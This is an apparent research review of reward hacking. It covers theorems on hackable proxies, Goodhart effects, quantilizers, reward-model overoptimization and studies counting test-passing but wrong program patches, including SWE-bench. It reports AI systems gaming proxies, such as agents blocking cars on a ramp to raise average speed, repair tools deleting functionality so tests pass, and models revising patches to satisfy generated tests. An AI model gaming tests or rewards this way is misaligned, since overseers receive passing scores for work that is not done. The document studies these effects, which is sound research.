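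These results describe only the endpoint of complete optimization, so they don't establish how many states score well along the way. They also depend on attributes competing. Avoiding the cat may delay the delivery robot by a second or not at all, and optimization doesn't favor breaking a requirement that can be met without lowering the score.

### What the theorems on hackability establish

The best-known theorems on reward hacking address a different question from the abundance claim and do not prove it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy reward and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*.

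Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies. Each reward assigns a value to each room, and a policy earns the sum for the rooms it cleans. If the designers want all three rooms clean, it is easy to calculate the share of top-scoring policies that are intended solutions.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Top-scoring policies | Intended share |
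|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | 2 | 50% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 4 | 25% |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 1 | 100% |

The top two rows follow the formula, with one and two rooms unchecked. The proxy in the first row is unhackable, yet half of its top scorers leave the kitchen dirty. If the threshold drops from two points to one, six policies pass and five of them are unintended solutions that leave some room dirty. In the last row, the proxy is hackable, but its only top scorer cleans the whole house. It is hackable because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone on the proxy (2 against 1) but lower on the true reward (2.5 against 3).

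The main theorem covers policies that can randomize, and applies to any collection of them that contains an *open set*, meaning a region where any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the region. On such a collection, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

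Allowing randomized policies makes the unhackable proxy in the table's first row hackable. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets 1 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and the attic half the time, averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. The theorem still applies if the collection is limited to policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, because that collection also contains an open set.

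Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues argued that any true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently from the true reward, provided at least two policies differ in how often they take some action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less) do not all lie on one line. The original condition is not enough when there are only two policies. A reward can rank the first higher, rank the second higher or tie them, so any non-trivial proxy either agrees with the true reward completely or reverses it. When the visit counts don't all lie on one line, one can alter the true reward gradually until some pair ties while others remain apart,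 and stop before any pair reverses.

On the abundance of unintended solutions, these theorems establish only that nearly every imperfect proxy misranks some pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and note that their definition also counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing agent might do more good by solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to stumble on a way to do so. They add that a measure based on the number of misranked policies would seem to need assumptions about how likely optimization is to encounter each one.

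One misranking can still change which policy scores highest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment where an agent that reaches the final goal must then spend a long time in an unrewarding state. If the proxy is wrong about just one state, and gives a stepping stone toward the goal a twentieth of the goal's reward, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays on the stepping stone forever.

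Another definition of hacking is based on the outcome of optimization instead of on pairs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) explains that this definition starts from a reference policy and requires the proxy and true rewards to be correlated on the situations that policy encounters. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy that is worse than the reference under the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one based on pairs. It allows the two rewards to diverge without limit in situations the reference policy never encounters. Similarly, a value of p measured on familiar behavior may be far too high for the behaviors that a search reaches later.

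### Rewards that cannot single out the intended solutions

Sometimes a check is missing because no reward of the usual form can separate the intended solutions from the rest, even when the designers know exactly what they want. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They asked when such a reward can make a chosen set of acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse.

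In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and the designers accept only the two policies that use a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the two policies that repeat the same action optimal, so half of the top scorers are unintended. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if each state has a list of allowed actions and the set contains all the policies that choose from those lists, and no others.

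The four-cell boat shows how quickly this can add unintended solutions. Suppose its designers accept steady laps in either direction, and runs have no fixed end. For both steady rules to be optimal, both moves must be allowed in every cell, which makes all 16 fixed rules optimal, including those that shuttle back and forth. Only 2 of the 16 are intended. On a ring of 20 cells, only 2 of about a million optimal rules would be intended.

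The designers can remove all the unintended solutions by rewarding only forward moves, but this also gives up half of the intended ones. They can also include the boat's previous move in the state, so that the reward can depend on whether the boat kept going the same way. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals used together can always characterize a chosen set of deterministic policies.

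Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. For each of a range of small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and was higher when acceptable policies could differ in score as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. This looser condition is the relevant one for a high-scoring set, because its policies must all score above a threshold but don't have to score the same.

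### Equally good models that behave differently

Supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples, provides evidence that high-scoring models differ in whether they meet unchecked requirements. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data (examples not used in training). Related research calls such a collection of near-optimal models a Rashomon set.

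D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same data and design, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of examples. They gave the models stress tests for properties that the held-out score didn't measure, such as similar performance across groups of people. Models with equivalent held-out scores differed on these tests in every application studied, from medical imaging to language processing.

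The differences between runs make this evidence about unchecked requirements. When a proxy rewards the wrong feature, all the models should share the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that scored well partly by relying on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In an underspecified process, by contrast, good and bad models score equally well, and an arbitrary choice determines which one the process produces.

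The experiment shows that p is below 1 for some requirements people care about. D'Amour and colleagues were not trying to estimate the share of acceptable models, but their design could be used to do so. The fraction of runs that pass a stress test estimates p for that requirement, and the fraction that pass all of them estimates the intended share without assuming the requirements are independent. Because the runs come from the training process, the estimate also weights models by how often training produces them.

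*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) addresses how much weight each of the equally good models gets. It draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, which assigns each solution a complexity λ. This complexity is lower for solutions that occupy a broader region of low error. If two solutions u and v fit n training examples equally well, Bayesian inference favors u by odds of roughly n^(λ_v − λ_u). With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are about a million to one, enough to outweigh the 31-to-1 ratio from counting patterns.

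Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simpler solution will often be a misaligned one, because human values are complicated. With too little data, the formula can favor the simpler solution even if it fits slightly worse. For some tasks, though, the simpler solution will be the intended one. The formula also describes Bayesian inference, and they acknowledge that ordinary training does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under Bayesian inference.

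## How the share of exploits changes at the highest scores

The share of exploits can change greatly with the score threshold, even after someone has settled what to count and how to weight it. Exploits can be very rare among the behaviors a system proposes and still make up nearly all of the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the behaviors a system proposes is an exploit, and every exploit scores 100. The rest are honest attempts at the task, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The designers would accept any honest attempt that reaches the threshold.

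| Score of at least | Honest attempts per million proposals | Exploits per million proposals | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 158,600 | 100 | 0.06% |
| 70 | 22,700 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 80 | 1,350 | 100 | 6.9% |
| 90 | 32 | 100 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 99.7% |

The number of exploits is the same in every row. Their share rises because fewer honest attempts reach the higher scores, and exploits become the majority at a score of about 87. Someone who inspected everything above 60 would find one exploit in about 1,600 behaviors and might reasonably call the proxy objective good.

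*Best-of-n selection*, a common way of optimizing a language model's answers, samples n behaviors and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In the example, the sample includes at least one exploit with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n, and when it does, an exploit almost always has the highest score. The last column below assumes that an honest attempt's true value equals its score and that an exploit's true value is zero.

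| n | Chance of meeting an exploit | Average score of the best honest attempt | Average true value of the behavior kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 65 | 65 |
| 100 | 1% | 75 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 82 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 89 | 33 |

True value peaks at about 77 when n is around 400, then falls. The system proposes exploits at the same rate throughout, so stronger selection causes all of the decline.

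Exploits no longer dominate the highest scores if honest attempts can also reach 100. Suppose 1 behavior in 100 does the task perfectly and scores 100, and everything else stays the same. Exploits then make up 0.06 percent of behaviors scoring above 60, 0.9 percent of those above 80 and 1 percent of those at 100. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it never picks an exploit more than about 1 percent of the time, however large n is. A wider spread of honest scores has a similar effect: if their standard deviation is 20, exploits make up only 1.6 percent of behaviors scoring at least 100.

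In general, let ε be the share of exploits among all proposals, and let E(t) and H(t) be the fractions of exploits and of honest attempts that score at least t. The odds of an exploit above the threshold are then

ε/(1 − ε) × E(t)/H(t).

If exploits and honest attempts have the same distribution of scores, the ratio E(t)/H(t) is 1 and exploits have the same share at every threshold. Rare exploits can outnumber honest attempts at high scores only if honest attempts become rare much faster than exploits as the threshold rises. That can easily happen with an open-ended game score like the one in CoastRunners, where the lagoon loop earned more than a normal race could. It is less likely when the score has a maximum that good work can reach, as when a correct program passes every test.

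### Proxy score as true value plus error

The example sorts behaviors into two kinds, but a more general approach treats the proxy score U as the sum of true value V and an error X. A behavior can then score high because it is good, because the proxy overrates it, or both. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that which of these explains the highest scores depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

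An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error larger than x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is independent of true value, its tail is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense) and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, and true value has a finite mean. Then, as the threshold t rises, the average true value of the behaviors that pass it approaches the average for all behaviors:

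E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V].

In that case, selecting for very high scores ends up gaining no true value on average. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, average true value instead grows without limit as the score threshold rises.

Comparing two behaviors, one worth 0 and one worth 1, shows why. If errors have a heavy tail, with a 1/x³ chance of an error above x, the better behavior is 37 percent more likely to score at least 10, but only 3 percent more likely to score at least 100. At high enough scores, selection hardly distinguishes between them. If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the better behavior is about 15,000 times as likely to score at least 10, and this ratio grows with the threshold.

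Heavy-tailed error alone doesn't make exploits the majority. Under these conditions, the distribution of true value among top scorers approaches the distribution among all proposals, so a high score becomes uninformative. If 90 percent of proposals are acceptable, about 90 percent of top scorers will be too. This result is also milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues count an agent's performance as detrimental only if it is worse than deploying no agent, and as catastrophic only if it is far worse. By that definition, an agent that gains nothing over harmless starting behavior is neither detrimental nor catastrophic.

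Whether the error is independent of true value matters as much as how heavy the tails are. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that measures excellent and terrible behaviors exactly but middling ones with a lot of noise. True value follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, yet among behaviors that score at least 5, middling ones outnumber excellent ones by more than 10,000 to 1. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value approaches a limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because the best middling behaviors need the smallest error to reach a high score.

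Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly penalize the model for moving away from its starting behavior, hoping to keep it where the proxy reward is accurate. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one gives more probability to outcomes that are rare under the other. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the proxy reward has a heavy tail. For any constant c, a policy can raise the probability of behaviors scoring above t to about c/t. Those behaviors add roughly c or more to its average reward, while the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows.

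Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 passages written by a chat model. Its scores on 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret, and a direct search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. These results suggest that the error is light-tailed, but they can't rule out rare exceptions because there are too many possible passages to search.

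### Quantilizers

If exploits dominate the very highest scores, an obvious response is to avoid always choosing the highest-scoring behavior. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, developed this idea in a 2016 paper on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks the behaviors in a base distribution by proxy score, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings even if doing so causes a crash. A quantilizer would instead pick from among good trading strategies, not necessarily the most profitable one.

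A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, so any behavior is at most 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. If the expected harm is C under the base distribution, it is guaranteed to be at most C/q under the quantilizer.

In the example with 1 exploit in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent picks an exploit 1 percent of the time, and the honest attempts it picks score about 77 on average instead of 50. With q = 0.1 percent, it picks an exploit 10 percent of the time. With q = 0.01 percent, it almost always picks an exploit, because nearly all of the top 0.01 percent of behaviors are exploits.

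The guarantee is therefore only as good as the base distribution. If 1 proposal in 50 is an exploit, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent could pick exploits every time without violating the bound. On the four-cell ring, where every sequence of eight moves scores eight points, a quantilizer that weights all sequences equally picks an unintended one 99.6 percent of the time, whatever q is. A base distribution learned from careful people would probably contain far fewer exploits, but most of the safety would then come from those people. Even rarity may not be enough if an exploit does enormous harm, because the bound is on expected harm.

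Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, since it makes any behavior at most n times as likely as before. If 1 proposal in 10,000 is an exploit, the chance of selecting an exploit is at most 0.1% for n = 10. For n = 10,000 the upper bound is 100%, so the guarantee no longer provides a useful limit.

A quantilizer chooses at random among behaviors above a threshold, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. So if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, making q smaller eventually eliminates the gain in true value.

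### Best-of-n selection against learned reward models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how far a developer can optimize against a learned model of human preferences before results get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, which they called *gold* scores, then selected a language model's answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of those answers.

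The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n selection it fit the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then tested it in a run that went up to 60,000, where it held.

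According to the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The fall is slow because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak were at n = 100, the whole gain would not be lost until n reached about 5 million. The fall is faster in the constructed example, where true value drops from 77 to 33 between n = 400 and n = 10,000.

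Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise but still raises the gold score. They suspect that the proxy learned patterns that hold only for ordinary answers. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when it no longer makes answers better. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that errors and true value were not independent, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

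*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* describes such a proxy as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true chance that a person would accept the answer, s is a spurious feature and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. With α = 0.5, an answer that people accept 90 percent of the time but that lacks the feature scores 0.45, while one that they accept 30 percent of the time but that has the feature in full scores 0.65. Selection for the proxy would favor the worse answer even if the feature usually accompanied good answers in the training data.

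More recent experiments give a better idea of when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the gold scores. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on new prompts. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

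√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Beyond a certain point, further selection is pointless because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good.

The best gold score each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless comparisons, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. Under the square-root formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40 percent.

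Neither experiment measures how many answers are exploits. Average gold scores can fall because a few of the selected answers are terrible or because many are slightly worse, and someone would have to read them to tell which. The gold scores also come from another model, whose own mistakes would not show up as a decline.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a more abstract version of the rise and fall, which they call Goldilocks' Law. A proxy that carries very little information about the designer's preferences can improve on the best policies available without any information, as long as those policies differ somewhat in value and the agent optimizes the proxy gently. Optimizing the same proxy without limit can be disastrous. In their simplest case, each outcome is safe or unsafe independently of the others, and each is attainable with some probability.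 If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe and 1 in a million is attainable, getting a safe outcome at least half the time requires a proxy with about 4 million bits of information about the designer's preferences.

That number depends heavily on the outcomes being independent, meaning that knowledge of one gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes of equal value wouldn't help much, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. If some outcomes in a large safe group are attainable when others are not, the designer needs far less information.

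### Capability and abrupt shifts

Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. The weaker algorithm can end up closer to what the designers wanted. In the constructed example, best-of-10 almost never finds an exploit, while best-of-10,000 usually does.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In each setting, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. True reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly once the networks passed a certain size.

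In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which were much more numerous, never had to brake. Average speed rose, but the average commute got much longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

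An agent's behavior can change abruptly without an abrupt change in the number of exploits. In the constructed example, exploits make up 6.9 percent of behaviors scoring at least 80 and 76 percent of those scoring at least 90. An agent that improves just enough to cross that range would appear to switch strategies suddenly, even though the set of possible behaviors hadn't changed. But Pan and colleagues didn't measure how many policies of each kind scored well, and another possible explanation is that the small networks couldn't learn to hold the cars back at the right time.

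Agents can exploit a proxy reward even when it correlates well with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found positive correlations in most of their settings, including some where true reward fell as agents became more capable. Correlation mostly reflects how the proxy ranks common behaviors, so exploits that make up 1 in 10,000 behaviors barely affect it unless their scores are extreme.

But more capable agents did not always do worse. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points, so both rewards rose together, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Gao and colleagues likewise found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their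 peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

These results are compatible because a more capable system can score higher on honest attempts as well as find exploits. If the honest attempts in the constructed example average 70 instead of 50, exploits make up 6.9 percent of behaviors scoring at least 100 and are not the majority at any threshold. But if the stronger system also proposes exploits more often, so that they are 1 in 100 proposals instead of 1 in 10,000, they are again the majority above a score of about 93.

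## Counts of correct and incorrect patches in program repair

Automatic program repair is one of the few fields where researchers have counted exploits and intended solutions directly. A repair system takes a program with a known bug and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It then searches for a patch, or change to the code, that makes every test pass. The tests are the proxy objective, and the threshold is a perfect score. A patch that passes every test is called a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct. People can read the plausible patches and judge which ones fix the bug without breaking anything else and which are exploits.

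### How SPR and Prophet work

Fan Long and Martin Rinard of MIT built two such systems, SPR and Prophet. Both start by running the faulty program on all its tests and ranking its statements by how likely each is to be at fault. A statement ranks higher if more failing tests and fewer passing tests execute it, and if it runs late in the failing tests. The systems then try a fixed set of edits on the top-ranked statements, by default the first 200. They can tighten or loosen the condition in an "if" statement, make a statement run only under a new condition, or insert a conditional exit from a loop or function. They can also initialize memory, swap a variable, constant or function for a similar one, or copy in a nearby statement after making such a swap in it.

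Many of these edits need a new condition. The system first leaves the condition blank and checks whether any series of true and false results would make the program pass its tests. If one would, the system looks for an actual condition that produces those results, such as a check that some variable equals a value it had during a failing test. This avoids a lot of useless testing, but the condition only has to produce the right results on the inputs in the tests.

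SPR and Prophet search the same patches in different orders. SPR follows hand-written rules, such as trying changes to existing conditions first. Prophet learns a statistical model from successful human patches and first tries the patches that the model rates most likely to be correct.

### Long and Rinard's count

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied 69 real bugs in eight open-source programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. They built 16 search spaces for each bug, or 1,104 in all. Each space covered the top 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements, with or without richer conditions and with or without richer replacement values.

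For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. For the other 24, Long and Rinard ran both systems on every space for up to 12 hours per run and checked whether the passing patches were correct. The table shows SPR's results when it edited the top 200 statements.

| Programs | Conditions | Passing patches | Correct patches | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except php | Baseline | 2,558 | 8 | 0.3% |
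| All except php | Richer | 10,823 | 6 | 0.06% |
| php | Baseline | 197 | 15 | 7.6% |
| php | Richer | 330 | 13 | 3.9% |

Under baseline conditions, SPR found about 319 wrong patches for every correct one outside php, and 12 in php. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's much stronger test suite. It has 8,471 tests, while the other programs have between 12 and 773.

For this proxy objective and this family of edits, a large majority of the passing patches that SPR found are wrong, but the size of that majority depends heavily on the counting method.

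### Counting by patch, by bug and by template

The totals combine bugs with very different numbers of passing patches. One libtiff bug accounts for 2,003 of the 2,558 passing patches outside php. Long and Rinard also list results for each bug, so each bug can be given equal weight. SPR's baseline search found passing patches for 21 bugs. Wrong patches outnumbered correct ones for 13 of these bugs, correct patches outnumbered wrong ones for 6, and the counts were equal for 2. For five of the php bugs, every passing patch was correct.

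The average share of correct patches per bug is 52 percent for php and 9 percent for the other programs, compared with 7.6 and 0.3 percent when all patches are pooled. Wrong patches are still the majority for most bugs outside php.

Near-duplicates also inflate the totals. SPR creates many of its patches from templates, which specify the kind of edit and its location but leave the condition open. Outside php, the 2,558 passing patches came from 2,170 templates. With richer conditions, which allow "greater than", "less than" and comparisons between two variables, the 10,823 passing patches came from only 603 templates. Many of the extra patches are different conditions in the same place that evaluate the same way on every test.

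The number of templates fell because SPR spent more of its 12 hours on each one. The time limit also affects the number of passing patches found. When SPR considered 2,000 statements instead of 200, it found 58 passing patches for php instead of 197, even though the larger space includes all the patches in the smaller one. The counts therefore cover only the part of the space that each system reached in 12 hours, which depends on its search order.

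Other limits affect the results in opposite directions. Leaving out the 45 bugs without a correct patch favors correct patches, because any passing patch for those bugs would have been wrong. But SPR's short list of edits can lower the number of correct patches, because it usually allows only one way to write a correct fix that a programmer could write in many ways. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies on passing patches, describes one study in which the code of 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' patches. A search over freely written code could therefore find more correct patches, as well as more wrong ones.

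Correctness was fairly easy to judge in Long and Rinard's study, because the correct patches were small and matched the developers' own, but it is often harder. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, which were unanimous for only 118 patches.

### Patches that delete functionality

Earlier repair systems also produced mostly wrong patches. Long and Rinard summarize a 2015 study of GenProg, RSRepair and AE that they coauthored with Zichao Qi and others. Of the patches that passed, 5 of 110 were correct for GenProg, 4 of 44 for RSRepair and 3 of 27 for AE. Most of the passing patches, including all the correct ones, amounted to a single change that deleted functionality.

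Deleting code can pass the tests when the bug is in code that a failing test runs but few passing tests do. Without that code, the failing test may no longer trigger the bug, and no other test detects the missing feature. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that only removed functionality, and it worked at least as well as the more elaborate systems.

Because of errors in the software that ran the tests, GenProg, RSRepair and AE originally accepted some patches that did not even pass. Wu and colleagues note that the php setup used the patched interpreter to help determine whether its own tests passed.

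Most patches were also wrong in a more recent collection from a system called PraPR. Researchers labeled 83 of its 1,988 passing patches, or about 4 percent, correct. Wu and colleagues warn against combining such rates into an overall figure, because studies differ in how they choose patches and decide which are correct.

### Programs that fit a few examples

A similar problem arises in program synthesis from examples, where a system writes a program from sample inputs and outputs. Suppose the input "Mary Smith" should give "Smith". The program could return the last word, the second word, everything after the first space, the last five characters, or "Smith" whatever the input. A second example, in which "John Stuart Mill" gives "Mill", rules out all of these except returning the last word. It doesn't rule out stranger programs, such as one that returns "Mill" for names starting with J and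 "Smith" for everyone else.

For very small problems, we can count every possibility. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on four yes-or-no inputs has to cover 16 cases, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, such rules. Ten different examples leave six cases untested, so 2^6, or 64, rules fit the examples, and only one of them is right in every case. This is the same formula as for unchecked requirements, with each untested case as a requirement.

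The count gives every rule equal weight, but a synthesis system can favor some rules over others. If it favors short programs, it will choose "return the last word" over the program that checks for a J, even though both fit the examples. This preference helps only when the intended program is among the simpler ones.

### Passing patches from language models

Language models write patches as ordinary code, usually after reading a description of the problem and parts of the program. SWE-bench, a common benchmark for these models, consists of real issues from Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality. The system is given the issue but not the tests used to check its patch.

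Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' tests, 68 of the patches, or 7.8 percent, failed. They also had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences in 260 patches.

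A patch that differs can still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. They estimated that 11.0 percent of all passing patches were wrong, assuming that the sample was typical and adding wrong patches that only the developers' tests had caught. If all 51 uncertain patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31 percent, still a minority. However, neither figure includes wrong patches that both sets of tests missed.

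Most of the uncertain cases came from issues that left details open. One issue, about an error when saving a matplotlib figure to a file, didn't specify whether the figure's drawing surface should be accessible after loading. A tool's patch fixed the error but left the loaded figure without its drawing surface, while the developers' fix kept the surface accessible.

Other SWE-bench studies also found that incorrect patches were in the minority. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites Aleithan and colleagues, who manually analyzed 251 patches from an agent using GPT-4 and found that 12.75 percent were incorrect but passed the tests.

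In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the largest 2026 figure for SWE-bench. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They had a language model write tests for code that the original tests had missed. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, then added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8 percent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. The average score fell by a similar amount on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

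The share of wrong patches was higher for the Linux kernel, where the proxy was weaker. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write patches for bugs that crash the kernel. A patch passed if programs known to trigger the crash ran on 26 virtual machines for ten minutes without crashing any of them. The researchers compared 31 randomly chosen passing patches with the developers' fixes. They classed 14 as wrong, 10 as plausibly correct and 7 as "helpful", meaning that these patches changed the right functions but didn't properly address the cause.

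Just under half of the 31 sampled patches were clearly wrong. If the helpful ones also count as failures, a majority, 21 of 31, didn't properly fix the bug. With so few patches, the true share of clearly wrong ones could easily be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. Shehada and colleagues note that CrashFixer, a more elaborate system for kernel bugs, had a similar rate of 51.89 percent.

Wrong patches can also become more common when a model keeps revising its work to pass tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models repaired programs using automatically generated tests, while researchers kept the benchmark's own tests hidden. Among the initial patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 failed the hidden tests. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, these counts rose to 64 of 251 and 71 of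 198. Wrong patches made up most of each model's net gain of 22 passing patches (14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o), but they remained a minority of all passing patches.

### Mistakes that pass the tests

A patch can be wrong without being a deliberate exploit. Some agents exploit tests on purpose, but the tools that Wang and colleagues studied had no access to the tests used to evaluate their patches. Of the 22 patches that the researchers judged wrong, 11 fixed the reported issue but accidentally broke something else, and 6 fixed it only for some inputs.

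One of the issues came from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In one mode, SymPy failed to create a point because it mistakenly detected imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. A tool instead turned the check off in that mode, so SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. This patch resembles the deletions that earlier repair systems produced, but a hurried programmer could make the same mistake.

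Yu and colleagues sampled 100 rejected patches and found that 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes. They suggest that training models to pass tests encourages shallow solutions. This may be true, but the patches alone don't show it, since incomplete understanding of a program would produce similar errors. The patches still count as exploits, whatever the cause.

### Tests that reject correct patches

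Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI chose 138 of the 500 tasks because models had performed inconsistently on them, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for behavior that wasn't described in the issue. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

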